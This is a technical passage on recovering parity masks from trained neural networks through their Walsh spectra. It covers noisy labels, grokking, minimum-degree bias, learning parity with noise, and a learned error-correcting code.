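| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 50.1% | 0.002 | 250,000 | 4 million |

A threshold of four standard errors is enough to test one mask chosen in advance, because the estimate of a zero coefficient is that far off only about once in 16,000 times. If we test all 19,600 three-bit masks of 50 bits, we should expect about one false alarm. A threshold of six standard errors is safer, and requires 90,000 queries at 51% accuracy.

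A blind search becomes impractical much sooner. The number of queries a Goldreich-Levin search needs grows roughly as 1/τ⁴, so lowering the threshold τ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the earlier estimate of 510 million queries to more than 300 billion. A candidate set of bits from the first-layer weights is therefore most useful when the network's accuracy is barely above chance.

The coefficient on the true mask may also not be the largest. At 51% accuracy, it accounts for only 0.04% of the energy, and even untrained networks can have larger coefficients on single bits. An analyst who has some of the noiseless labelled examples can still use them to identify the true mask. At 60% accuracy, at most 25 masks have coefficients large enough to be candidates, and each wrong mask has about a one-in-a-million chance of fitting 20 random examples. Checking the candidates against 20 examples will therefore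 almost certainly leave only the true mask. At 51%, there may be 2,500 candidates, but 30 examples are enough.

Accuracy measured on 8,192 test inputs has a standard error of about 0.55 percentage points near 50%, or 0.011 on the coefficient. The coefficient could therefore be 0.02 even when the accuracy curve looks flat at 50%, and 40,000 queries would be enough to detect it.

Some networks are too small to ever get past this stage. In their width experiments, Barak and colleagues counted networks with one or two hidden units as successful on a three-bit parity once they reached 55% accuracy. Such a network cannot compute the parity exactly, but 1,600 queries are enough to test whether its output has a coefficient of 0.1 on the mask.

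### Half a mask

If the rule is x₃x₇x₁₂, any accuracy above 50% comes entirely from the Walsh coefficient on the full mask, {3, 7, 12}. A partial mask such as {3, 7} predicts the label no better than chance, so training does not directly increase its coefficient on the way to the full mask. A half-trained network may still have coefficients on smaller masks, as by-products of its hidden units, but they don't measure how much of the parity it has learned.

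The first-layer weights can reveal part of the mask because each mask bit has its own gradient. Take a ReLU neuron with weights (3, 1, 1, 1, 1) and no bias, and suppose the label is x₁x₂. When x₁ = +1, the neuron is active on 15 of the 16 settings of the other bits, and when x₁ = −1, it is active on only one. As in the earlier five-bit example, the gradients are Walsh coefficients of this on/off pattern:

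| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bits 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1/16 | 7/16 | 1/16 |
| Weight before the step | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight after a step of size 4 | 3.25 | 2.75 | 0.75 |

The movement score picks out only bit 2, which is half of the mask. The weights are largest on bits 1 and 2, but the weight on bit 1 is large only because it started out large. The gradient on bit 2 is large because the neuron already depends strongly on bit 1, the other bit in the mask. In a network with many hidden units, different units will start with large weights on different bits, so combining the units is more likely to give the whole mask.

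If a candidate mask from an early-stopped network fails the test, it is therefore worth trying to add bits to it before discarding it. For example, if the input has 50 bits and the weights show two of the three in the mask, only 48 possibilities remain for the third.

### Staircase functions

The spectrum does reveal bits one at a time if the rule also contains smaller parities. A staircase function is a sum of parities in which each parity uses all the bits of the previous one plus one more, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same kind of network on a ten-term staircase and on its last term alone, the parity of bits 1 to 10. The inputs had 30 bits, and the network had five ReLU layers of width 40 with skip connections.

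The network never did better than a trivial prediction when trained on the parity alone, and none of the plotted coefficients grew to a useful size. When trained on the staircase, it learned the coefficients on {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on in order, up to the ten-bit mask. So the network could represent the ten-bit parity, but gradient descent found it only when the target also included the smaller parities.

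The five-weight neuron shows why the smaller parities help. When all its weights are 1, the x₁x₂ term gives a gradient of size 3/16 on bit 2. The x₁ term can increase the weight on bit 1 without depending on any other bit, and once that weight reaches 3, the gradient on bit 2 grows to 7/16. The gradient on bit 3 can then grow in the same way. With the ten-bit parity alone, the gradient on each mask bit starts out as a degree-nine coefficient, which is usually tiny.

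Abbe and colleagues prove a more general result. They require every mask of two or more bits with a nonzero coefficient to contain a mask with one bit fewer whose coefficient is also nonzero. If, in addition, the nonzero coefficients are neither too large nor too small, a suitable network can learn the function in time polynomial in the number of bits and terms. The proof is for quadratic hidden units and layer-by-layer training, so it does not directly cover the ReLU network in the experiment.

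If training on x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ stops when the network has learned only the first two terms, the analyst will find peaks on {1} and {1, 2} but no sign of bit 3. The analyst can tell from the loss that a term is missing, because by Parseval's theorem its absence adds 1 to the mean squared error, but can't tell which bits the term contains. The staircase pattern suggests trying {1, 2} plus one more bit.

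These readings should use the network's raw output rather than its sign. The three terms of this staircase behave like three independent random signs, so the sign of their sum is a majority vote. That vote has a coefficient of 0.5 on each of the three masks and −0.5 on {1, 3}, which is not in the rule.

### Too few examples

Gradient descent can fail to find a mask even when the training data determine it. Merrill and colleagues trained each of the networks described earlier on 1,000 examples of a three-bit parity of 40 bits. Checking all 9,880 possible masks against these examples would easily find the right one, since even the best wrong mask would typically fit only about 570 of the 1,000.

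The networks instead reached 100% training accuracy while their test accuracy was still near chance. Much later, test accuracy jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

To find which hidden units controlled the output, Merrill and colleagues removed units, starting with those whose incoming weights were smallest, for as long as the predictions stayed the same. Many units were necessary before the jump, but only the six or eight mentioned earlier were necessary afterwards. The average norm of these units was about the same as that of the others until shortly before the jump, when it began to grow rapidly. The weights in the rest of the network slowly shrank, including those of the units that had been dominant while it was memorising the training set. The pattern was similar with weight decay ten times weaker and with a four-bit mask.

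These norms are for hidden units, but we read the mask from the columns of input bits, so we have to estimate the column norms. Suppose the weights of all 1,000 units have a standard deviation of s, and six units also have weights of size w on the three mask bits. The six units add about 6w² to each mask column's squared norm, which would otherwise be about 1000s². Chance can make the largest column's squared norm about 10% above the average, so the mask becomes visible only when w is roughly 4s or more. Column norms are therefore unlikely to show the mask long before the jump. After the jump, the other units have shrunk, so the three mask columns should stand out.

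Individual rows of the first-layer weight matrix can help earlier in training than column sums. Once a few units start to grow, the analyst can look only at the bits with large weights in those units' rows, instead of summing each column over a thousand rows. Counting the active units requires only training inputs, so the analyst can also detect the transition without a labelled test set.

It is unclear whether the mask can be detected in the network's outputs before accuracy jumps. The test set had only 100 strings, so the standard error was about 5 percentage points in accuracy, or 0.1 in the mask's Walsh coefficient. A coefficient of 0.1 would have been easy to miss in a single run, although 1,600 queries to the network would probably have found it.

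High training accuracy with test accuracy near 50% does not mean grokking will follow. Barak and colleagues varied the number of training examples for a network with 100 hidden units. With many examples, training and test accuracy rose together. With fewer, the network first overfitted and then generalised, and with too few it never learned the rule. Stronger weight decay let it learn the rule from fewer examples, but when the decay was too strong, training failed.

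A network that has overfitted may also have learned part of the rule. Merrill and colleagues trained a Transformer to add pairs of numbers, and before grokking, its test accuracy matched the share of test pairs whose reverse was in the training set. It had apparently learned that order doesn't matter in addition. On division, where order does matter, test accuracy was near zero before grokking.

### False peaks at low degree

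A network trained on few examples can also have large coefficients on masks that are not in the rule. Gorji and colleagues showed this with five functions of ten bits. Each function was a sum of five parities with equal coefficients, with one mask of each size from one to five. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 100, 100 and 10 units on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs, and computed the exact spectrum after every pass through the data. They used five training sets and five random seeds for each function, for 125 runs in total.

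The networks learned the low-degree terms first and failed to learn the high-degree ones. They also acquired coefficients on low-degree masks that were not in the target. For masks of two and three bits, the error in the spectrum fell at first and then rose, while the total energy at those degrees kept growing, so much of the later energy was going to the wrong masks. Stopping training earlier would have given a more accurate spectrum at these degrees, but the high-degree terms would still have been missing.

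Chance correlations in a small training set are one likely source of such peaks. Suppose the training set has 200 random examples labeled by a five-bit parity. The measured correlation between the label and a wrong mask has a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the largest correlation among the 55 masks with one or two bits will typically be around 0.2. A network that fits low-degree masks more easily can use these correlations to reduce its training error, even though they are useless on new inputs.

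A result by Yang and Salman, summarised by Gorji and colleagues, gives some theoretical support for the preference for low degrees. It applies to infinitely wide networks and uses their kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. Each parity is an eigenvector of these kernels, and the networks learn parities with larger eigenvalues faster. The eigenvalues decrease with degree only when even and odd degrees are considered separately, and the result does not give the rate of decrease.

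These peaks are real coefficients of the trained network, so more queries to it will confirm them even though they don't reflect the rule. A second network trained on a different sample is less likely to repeat peaks caused by chance correlations. The analyst can also test each mask against labelled examples not used in training.

When Gorji and colleagues added a penalty on the sum of the absolute Walsh coefficients, the network learned all five target terms, including the high-degree ones, from the same 200 examples. A hashed version of the penalty, which needs less computation, came closer to this result as they increased the number of hash buckets from 32 to 256. The penalty also suppressed the false low-degree coefficients. It acts during training, so it cannot correct the spectrum of a network that is already trained.

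Low degree is also a poor reason to trust a peak. Gorji and colleagues fitted a function with few nonzero coefficients to each of two real datasets, one on protein brightness and one on the running time of GPU code, and then deleted some of the coefficients. Keeping the largest coefficients predicted unseen data better than keeping the lowest-degree ones.

### Masks that the training inputs cannot tell apart

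If bit 5 always equals x₁x₂ during training, the masks {5} and {1, 2} fit the data equally well, as in the earlier codeword example, and so does any mixture (1 − α)x₅ + αx₁x₂. Every other mask also has a partner that takes the same values on the training data. We can find it by removing whichever of bits 1, 2 and 5 the mask contains and adding the ones it lacks, so {1, 3} becomes {2, 3, 5}. Each further independent constraint of this kind doubles the number of matching masks, so ten constraints put every mask in a group of 1,024 whose members no amount of training data can tell apart.

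An analyst can use uniformly random queries to find out which mask or mixture a trained network learned. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, did this with inputs of 15 bits. Their target was

x₁x₂ − 1.25x₂x₃ + 1.5x₁x₃,

and every training input satisfied x₁x₂x₃ = +1. On such inputs, the target is identical to x₃ − 1.25x₁ + 1.5x₂. They trained on all the allowed inputs and then calculated the Walsh coefficients over all 2¹⁵ inputs, repeating each experiment ten times.

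Transformers learned a function very close to the single-bit version, with coefficients near zero on the two-bit masks. Random-feature models, in which the first layer is random and only the output weights are trained, did the same. Ordinary networks with four hidden layers learned a mixture, with noticeable coefficients on the two-bit masks as well. If bit 5 equals x₁x₂, we should therefore expect a Transformer to learn {5}, even if whoever made the data intended {1, 2}.

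Abbe and colleagues call the simplest fit the minimum-degree interpolator. Among all functions that match the training data, it has the least energy at the highest degree. Among functions that tie, it has the least energy at the next degree down, and so on. Abbe and colleagues prove that random-feature models approach this function as the input gets longer, if the rule involves a fixed number of bits and the activation is suitable. Gradient descent that starts with output weights of zero finds the smallest output weights that fit the data. A random hidden unit with d inputs typically has a squared coefficient of order 1/dᵏ on a given mask of k bits. Building x₁x₂ from such units therefore takes output weights about √d times as large as building x₅ does.

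The lowest-degree solution doesn't always use the fewest bits. If bits 3 and 5 are always equal in training and the label is x₃, the minimum-degree interpolator is 0.5x₃ + 0.5x₅, because its energy at degree one is 0.5, compared with 1 for x₃ alone. The spectrum would then have two equal peaks, although one bit is enough to determine the label.

The preference for low degree also has exceptions. A Transformer trained on a parity of four bits, with one of them fixed during training, almost recovered the full four-bit parity when it had no other input bits. Adding a few irrelevant bits made the coefficient on the four-bit mask fall rapidly.

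Transformers in which each position can attend only to earlier ones were less predictable. Abbe and colleagues gave them 16 bits and a two-bit parity with one of its bits fixed at +1. Without position information, the two-bit parity's average share α was 0.55 for one placement of the bits, 0.47 for another, and at most 0.15 for the other six. With position information, the largest share was 0.17.

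The sign output doesn't show such mixtures. The sign of 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁ is x₀x₁ on every input, but if the coefficients were 0.53 and 0.47, it would be x₁. These values are close to the two unusual cases above, so a small difference between networks can completely change the mask that the sign output shows. The Walsh spectrum of the raw output includes both coefficients.

A bit that never changes in training is the simplest case of a restricted input. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves that the minimum-degree interpolator does not depend on such bits. Any function that fits the training data still fits it when these bits are fixed at their training values, and if the function depended on them, fixing them moves energy to lower degrees. If x₀ were always +1, a network that learned the minimum-degree interpolator would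 therefore learn x₁x₂x₃ from the four-bit parity x₀x₁x₂x₃, and the analyst could not tell from the network's Walsh spectrum that the parity uses bit 0.

The movement score can be misleading for a bit that is fixed during training, because the weights on that bit still change. If x₀ is always +1, each hidden unit's weight on bit 0 has the same gradient as its bias. Abbe and colleagues point this out for linear networks, and the same argument applies to any first layer with biases. The column for bit 0 can therefore move a lot even though the bit carried no information in training. An analyst can recognise this by comparing the column's change with the change in the biases.

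Leaving combinations of bits out of training can affect the raw output and its sign differently. Suppose the rule is x₁x₂ but the pair (−1, −1) never occurs in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which has no x₁x₂ term. Its sign is +1 only when both bits are +1, so the sign has a coefficient of 0.5 on {1, 2}. In the experiments, the Transformer and the random-feature model again had raw coefficients near zero on the two-bit mask.

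Restricting the inputs can even make the mask easier to read. Suppose each training string contains at most one −1. On these strings, a parity on a mask S of k bits equals

1 − k + Σ xᵢ, summed over the bits i in S,

because the output changes from +1 to −1 only if the single −1 is in the mask. A network that learned this function would not compute the parity on other inputs, but its spectrum would have a separate peak on each mask bit. Abbe and colleagues tested less extreme limits by training ordinary networks on the parity of all 15 input bits, with at most 6 to 10 bits equal to −1. As they lowered the limit, the coefficient on the full mask shrank and those on smaller masks grew.

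They also used this effect to speed up training. They started with strings that had few −1s and gradually allowed more, so that the network could learn the mask through smaller parities, much as it does with a staircase. The network learned a parity of 30 bits this way, but the same network failed to learn it from up to 100,000 examples in the usual order.

The preference for low degree also depends on how the inputs are coded. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, study inputs with more than two possible values. Random-feature models still learn the minimum-degree fit if the values are coded as complex roots of unity, which generalise the signs +1 and −1. If the values are coded as ordinary integers, neither random-feature models nor Transformers necessarily learn that fit.

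## What label noise does to each reading

Suppose the true rule is χ_S and each training label has the wrong sign with probability η, independently of the input. Even if a network learns the rule perfectly, its Walsh coefficient on S depends on which of its outputs the analyst measures. The first-layer weights still concentrate on the bits in S, but this takes more training examples.

### One network, several coefficients

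For a given input x, the label is χ_S(x) with probability 1 − η and −χ_S(x) with probability η, so its average is (1 − 2η)χ_S(x). This average is the best output for a network trained with the squared loss.

With the logistic loss, the best network gives the correct label a probability of 1 − η. Its probability for the label +1, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, is again (1 − 2η)χ_S(x). Its raw output is the log-odds of that label, ln((1 − η)/η) χ_S(x).

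With the hinge loss, by contrast, the best raw output is χ_S(x) itself, whatever the noise rate. On an input where χ_S(x) = +1, the average loss for a raw output f between −1 and 1 is 1 − (1 − 2η)f, which falls until f reaches 1. Above 1, the average loss is η(1 + f), which rises with f.

| Flip rate η | Coefficient of the rescaled probability | Coefficient of the log-odds | Coefficient of the sign output | Best accuracy on noisy labels |
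|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | no limit | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1 | 51% |

The last column is the score of a network that always outputs the true parity, because such a network disagrees with every wrong label. More generally, a network that agrees with the parity on a fraction a of inputs matches a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η of the noisy labels. Rearranging this gives the sign output's coefficient on the mask:

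2a − 1 = (2 × noisy accuracy − 1)/(1 − 2η).

For example, an accuracy of 70% on labels with 20% noise gives a coefficient of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. That is above 1/2, so no other mask can have a coefficient as large.

### Noise or incomplete learning?

A coefficient of 0.6 on the rescaled probability could come from any of these networks:

| Training labels and what the network learned | Coefficient of the probability | Coefficient of the sign | Mean square of the probability | Accuracy on fresh labels |
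|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong, rule fully learned | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 80% |
| All correct, network right on 80% of inputs and always certain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 80% |
| All correct, network right everywhere but only 80% confident | 0.6 | 1 | 0.36 | 100% |
| 10% wrong, network right on 87.5% of inputs and 90% confident | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 80% |

The first two rows have the same probability coefficient and the same accuracy, but their sign coefficients differ. The sign coefficient is 1 if the network has learned the whole rule and 0.6 if it has learned the rule only partly, for instance because training stopped early. Dividing the probability's coefficient by the probability's root mean square gives the same value as the sign coefficient in all four rows, because each network is equally confident on every input.

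In the fourth row, the ratio of the two coefficients is 0.6/0.75 = 0.8, which equals 1 − 2η for a noise rate η of 10%. This way of estimating the noise works only if the network's confidence matches the noise in its labels, which it doesn't in the third row. The network in that row gives exactly the same outputs as the one in the first row, so no set of queries can distinguish them, but a few dozen fresh labels can, because one network matches 80% of them and the other matches all of them.

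### Wrong input bits

Errors in the input bits have a different effect. Suppose the labels are correct, but each bit that the network receives is wrong with probability η. Given a received string z, each true bit xᵢ equals zᵢ times a random sign whose average is 1 − 2η. The signs are independent, so the average of χ_S(x) is

(1 − 2η)ᵏ χ_S(z),

where k is the number of bits in the mask. At η = 0.2, the coefficient for a three-bit mask is 0.6³ = 0.216, compared with 0.6 for the same rate of label noise. For ten bits it is about 0.006.

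With a single parity, input noise and label noise have the same effect but at different rates. Input noise of 20% on a three-bit mask, for example, is equivalent to label noise of 39.2%. The two can be distinguished when a rule has masks of several sizes, because label noise shrinks every coefficient by the same factor and input noise shrinks those of larger masks more. The majority of three bits has coefficients of 0.5 on each bit and −0.5 on all three together. Label noise of 20% changes these to 0.3 and −0.3, whereas input noise of 20% changes them to 0.3 and −0.108.

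### The cost in training examples

The gradient on a first-layer weight is an average of terms that each include the label as a factor. Label noise multiplies each term by an independent sign with average 1 − 2η, so the expected gradient on every weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. As Barak and colleagues point out, a Fourier gap of γ becomes (1 − 2η)γ. The ratio of the expected gradients on mask bits to those on other bits does not change.

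The sampling noise does not shrink, because changing the sign of a term leaves its size the same. The number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows as one over the square of the gap, so label noise multiplies it by 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at η = 0.4 and 2,500 at η = 0.49. For the 51-bit neuron with equal weights described earlier, the sufficient batch sizes become:

| Mask size | Clean labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong |
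|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24,000 | 67,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 | 64 million | 180 million | 1.6 billion |
| 6 | 17 billion | 47 billion | 430 billion |

The same factor applies to the movement score when training uses many small batches. Label noise multiplies the steady drift of the mask weights by 1 − 2η but doesn't change the random walk from batch noise, so the drift takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many steps to exceed the random walk.

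Much less data is enough to identify the mask by brute force. With 50 input bits and a three-bit mask, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound show that about 340 labelled examples single out the right mask at η = 0.2 with 99% confidence. At η = 0.4 it takes about 3,040, and at η = 0.49 about 304,000. Barak and colleagues give the general scaling as k log n divided by the square of the noise factor. (Their text and a figure caption define that factor differently. The caption's definition, 1 − 2η, is the one that fits their gradient formula.)

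Once a network has learned the rule, noise in its training labels no longer increases the number of queries needed. The network's sign output has a coefficient of 1, so the usual 1,060 queries are enough to test one mask even if 49% of the training labels were wrong.

### Noisy parities in practice

The published experiments on noisy parities report accuracy, and none described here computed a Walsh spectrum or a support score. But clean accuracy on uniformly random inputs determines one Walsh coefficient, the one on the true mask, and the experimenters know that mask.

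Barak and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on the parity of three of 50 input bits, using five random seeds and several batch sizes and noise rates. They measured accuracy on clean labels. The networks learned the rule even with 49% of the training labels wrong, although training took far longer with small batches and high noise. At a constant learning rate, some runs settled below 100% accuracy. The networks therefore cannot be learning parities by imitating Gaussian elimination, which fails on noisy labels.

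In *TESLA*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) used noisy labels in both training and testing. TESLA is an activation function made of sines and cosines with learned coefficients, which suits parity because a parity switches between 1 and −1 as the number of −1s increases. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 units and learned from 100,000 examples with 5% to 30% of labels wrong. The accuracies below come from the paper, and the coefficients follow from them by the formula above.

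| Flip rate | Accuracy, 24 bits | Coefficient, 24 bits | Accuracy, 32 bits | Coefficient, 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 95.9% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 89.8% | 0.99 | 85.8% | 0.89 |
| 0.2 | 78.5% | 0.95 | 78.1% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 | 65.5% | 0.78 | 68.8% | 0.94 |

The accuracy on 32 bits falls from 96% to 69%, but the coefficient hardly changes, so almost all of the fall comes from wrong test labels. On 24 bits, the network trained with 30% noise did learn the rule less well, but its coefficient of 0.78 is still large enough to identify the mask.

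The accuracy of networks with ReLU and other common activations fell towards 50% as the number of bits grew. A network with a plain sine activation matched TESLA in easier settings but scored 49.5% on 24 bits with 30% noise. In a version of the task with 10% noise and a hidden random mask, TESLA's accuracy stayed high up to 27 bits. Ko and colleagues tested which networks can learn noisy parities, but did not try to read a mask from any of them.

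### Getting a secret out of a trained network

In learning parity with noise (LPN), cryptographers call the mask the secret. In *Practically Solving LPN in High Noise Regimes Faster Using Neural Networks*, Jiang, Wen and Chen (2023) trained networks on noisy parities and then recovered the secret. They used the logistic loss and networks with one hidden layer, usually of 1,000 ReLU units.

When fresh examples are unlimited, the secret mask can be read from the network with one query per bit. The query for bit i is a string in which only that bit is 1. The string's parity under the mask is 1 exactly when the mask contains bit i, so an output above 0.5 means that the bit is in the mask.

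This uses far fewer queries than the flipping vote, but it relies on the network being right on n particular strings. If a network were right 80% of the time and its errors fell independently on these strings, a 20-bit secret would be recovered correctly only about 1% of the time. But Jiang and colleagues report that the method usually worked at 80% accuracy, so the errors must have fallen mostly on other strings. This isn't guaranteed for other networks. At the same accuracy, the flipping vote takes about 8,000 queries for 20 bits and works wherever the errors fall.

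The study also measured how long the network had to train on 20-bit problems to reach 80% accuracy on clean labels. Gaussian elimination here means repeatedly guessing which examples are error-free and solving for the secret from them.

| Flip rate | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)² | Network, one GPU | Elimination, 64-core processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 25 | 39 s | 0.4 s |
| 0.45 | 100 | 70 s | 5.8 s |
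| 0.49 | 2,500 | 197 s | 22 s |
| 0.495 | 10,000 | 323 s | 312 s |
| 0.498 | 62,500 | 730 s | 6,407 s |

From the first row to the last, the factor grows 2,500-fold, but the network's training time grows only 19-fold. Jiang and colleagues derive the factor for a simplified training method. In practice they used batches of up to about a million examples, and a batch that large may average away more noise than an easy problem requires. The factor therefore predicts running times poorly, though it still describes how much data a gradient estimate needs.

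Classical attacks produce noise rates like 49.8% because they XOR examples together to cancel input bits. The XOR of eight labels that are each wrong 25% of the time is wrong 49.8% of the time. In one demonstration, Jiang and colleagues reduced 12 billion examples of a 125-bit problem to 110 million 26-bit examples with this noise rate.

With a fixed supply of about 100 million examples of 20 bits, the network reached only about 52% accuracy on clean labels, a coefficient of 0.04. The analyst can still recover the secret from it in four steps:

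1. Generate new random strings and let the network label them.
2. Add a random extra bit to each string and XOR it into the label, so that a network that prefers one answer still produces balanced labels.
3. Solve for the mask from small random sets of these examples, many times over, and keep the candidates that fit the network's labels best.
4. Check the candidates on original noisy examples that training did not use.

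Raising the share of correct labels from 50.2% to 52% means that recognising the right candidate takes 100 times fewer labels, because the coefficient grows from 0.004 to 0.04. The chance that a set of 20 labels is entirely correct only doubles, from about one in a million to two in a million. Steps 1 to 3 usually took less than two minutes. The check in step 4 used 10 million examples because it had to work with the original noise.

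Jiang and colleagues did not compare their method with the Walsh transform, which should find the mask without a network when the strings are this short and the data this plentiful. With 26 bits, one can add up the noisy labels for each of the 67 million possible strings and transform the totals. If the 110 million examples are independent, the true mask's estimated coefficient is about 0.004 with a standard error of about 0.0001, or roughly 40 standard errors above zero. Pavlov's timings suggest that the transform itself would take a fraction of a second.

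When examples were scarce, Jiang and colleagues guessed whether the last bit was in the secret and tested the guess by training a network. They XORed the bit into the labels if the guess was yes, then trained on the remaining bits. The labels are still a noisy parity of those bits if the guess was right, but have no correlation with any function of them if it was wrong, so a test accuracy clearly above 50% confirms the guess.

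For 40-bit strings, this took about 1,400 examples at 10% noise, 66,000 at 20% and 1.5 million at 30%. That is about a thousandfold increase, of which the noise factor accounts for only a factor of four. The rest probably comes from the mask, which grew from 4 to 8 to 12 bits because the experimenters set its size to the noise rate times the number of bits.

### Memorised wrong labels

So far, the ideal network has ignored the wrong labels. Networks that see the same training set repeatedly can also memorise them. Suppose the training set contains a fraction ρ of all 2ⁿ inputs, and the network reproduces every training label but follows the parity everywhere else. It then disagrees with the parity on a fraction ηρ of all inputs, so its sign output has a coefficient of 1 − 2ηρ. The reading depends on where the analyst samples:

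| Inputs sampled | Formula | 10 bits, half of all inputs in training, η = 0.2 | 50 bits, 100,000 training inputs, η = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training inputs | 1 − 2η | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| All inputs | 1 − 2ηρ | 0.8 | almost exactly 1 |
| Inputs outside the training set | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the 10-bit case, the memorised errors put 36% of the energy on wrong masks. The errors fall at random, so this energy spreads over all 1,023 wrong masks and is unlikely to create a convincing false peak. A typical coefficient on a wrong mask is about 0.02, and the largest is near 0.07. In the 50-bit case, random queries will almost never hit a memorised error. An analyst can check whether the network memorised noise by measuring the coefficient on the training inputs as well as on fresh ones.

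Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained networks that come close to this ideal case, though on modular addition instead of parity and with 10% of the training labels random. Without weight decay, the networks fitted all the training labels but failed on test pairs. With a weight decay of 0.0001, they fitted nearly all the clean and random labels and scored nearly 100% on the test pairs. At 0.0005 they learned the rule but no longer fitted the random labels, and at 0.001 they failed to train.

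Memorisation can also cause errors on new inputs. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, study networks that fit every label and have the shortest possible description. They prove that such a network's error rate on new inputs is at most proportional to the fraction of wrong labels, plus a term that vanishes as the data grow. An error rate of η on new inputs would give a coefficient of 1 − 2η, the same as on the training inputs. The bound therefore allows a reading below 1 on new inputs, though the proof does not cover whether gradient descent finds these networks.

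Memorisation should affect the first-layer weights more evenly than it affects the function. In plain gradient descent, each example changes a hidden unit's weights by a multiple of its input vector. The vector's entries are all ±1, so memorising one example changes the weights on mask bits and other bits by equal amounts. Suppose the column norms are 4 for mask bits and 1 for the rest, and memorisation adds 15 to every squared norm. The norms become 5.6 and 4, so their ratio falls from 4 to 1.4.

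False mask bits can appear if many hidden units store the same combination of examples. The contributions of those examples then add up differently on different bits, and more units do not average out the differences. With 47 bits outside the mask, the largest of these contributions would typically be about 2.4 times their root mean square. Looking at one unit at a time won't help, but training a second network on different examples should, as it does for false low-degree peaks.

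Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, analyse how learning the rule competes with memorising examples. Each input in their setting has two parts, a fixed signal vector multiplied by the true label and a random vector unrelated to the label. They write each hidden unit's weights as the sum of its starting weights, a multiple of the signal vector, and a multiple of each training example's random vector. The multiple of the signal vector measures how far the weights have moved towards the true feature, so it is the closest thing to a support score in these studies of label noise.

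They prove that training has two stages. In the first, the multiple of the signal exceeds all the others, and the network gives every training example its true label, even when the training label is wrong. In the second, the random vectors outweigh the signal for some of the wrongly labelled examples, and the network starts to reproduce their wrong labels. Its test error is then at least half the flip rate, or half the smaller rate if the two classes have different rates. This bound is for test inputs that reuse the training examples' random vectors with fresh noise added, so it describes inputs near the training set better than uniformly random ones.

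Wang and colleagues took the Fourier transform of each hidden unit's weights in trained networks and computed the share of the energy at its strongest frequency. This is a spectrum of the weights over the numbers being added, not a Walsh spectrum of the output. With 10% random labels and suitable weight decay, the units that grew had most of their energy at one frequency, and the clean examples drove nearly all of that growth. They also proved that the main part of the gradient is multiplied by one minus the fraction of random labels. For two classes, a random label is wrong half the time, so this is the same factor of 1 − 2η as for parity.

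Stopping training early to protect a network from label noise is risky for parities, because a parity's mask bits don't correlate directly with the label. The network can therefore memorise its examples first and find the mask later, as in grokking. Han and colleagues conclude that early stopping does protect a network, since it learns the signal first, but the signal they studied correlates directly with the label. Jiang and colleagues saw memorisation come first when they trained on 185,362 examples of 44 bits with 20% noise. In the run whose test accuracy rose most, the rise came only after the network had fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Weight decay was a better remedy in their experiments. On the same kind of problem, the right amount halved the number of examples needed, from about 131,000 to 66,000, but three times as much made training fail even with 520,000.

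## Masks read from networks trained on codes and ciphers

In the experiments so far, the researchers chose the mask themselves and could compare each reading with it. A network trained to design an error-correcting code or attack a cipher has no known mask to compare with, because its training labels aren't the parity of a chosen mask. If it computes a parity, that is because the parity helped with some other task. The analyst therefore needs an outside check, such as the full truth table, a decoder built from the masks, or the cipher itself.

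### A code designed by a network

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it despite noise. TurboAE is an encoder network and a decoder network trained together to minimise the decoder's loss on the message bits. The encoder takes 100 message bits and has three blocks, each of which outputs 100 signs. The third block receives the message in shuffled order. Gaussian noise then disturbs all 300 signs, and the decoder estimates the message from the result.

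Each encoder block is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position. Its two layers each use windows of five positions, so output j can depend on at most nine message bits, from j − 4 to j + 4. First-layer weights are of limited use here because each applies to an offset within a window, and output j combines five overlapping windows, so a large weight at one offset doesn't single out one message bit.

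In *Interpreting Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes* (2022), Devroye, Mohammadi and colleagues measured the influence of every message bit on every output of the learned function and drew the results as a heatmap. Apart from a few outputs at the ends of the string, output j depended on at most five message bits, from j − 2 to j + 2, although the architecture allowed nine. Five bits have only 32 settings, so the researchers could write out the truth table and find the exact rule for each block.

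| Block | Exact rule for output j | Settings where the best parity fits | Largest coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | negated XOR of all five bits, with 3 exceptions | 29 of 32 | −0.81 |
| 2 | XOR of bits j − 2, j − 1, j and j + 2 | 32 of 32 | 1 |
| 3 | XOR of bits j − 1, j + 1 and j + 2, flipped when bits j − 2 and j are both 0 | 24 of 32 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |

Only the second block computes a single parity. The third has four masks tied at 0.5 in absolute value: {j − 1, j + 1, j + 2} alone, that set with either of the other two bits, and that set with both. The third block therefore has no single mask, just as the majority of three bits has none.

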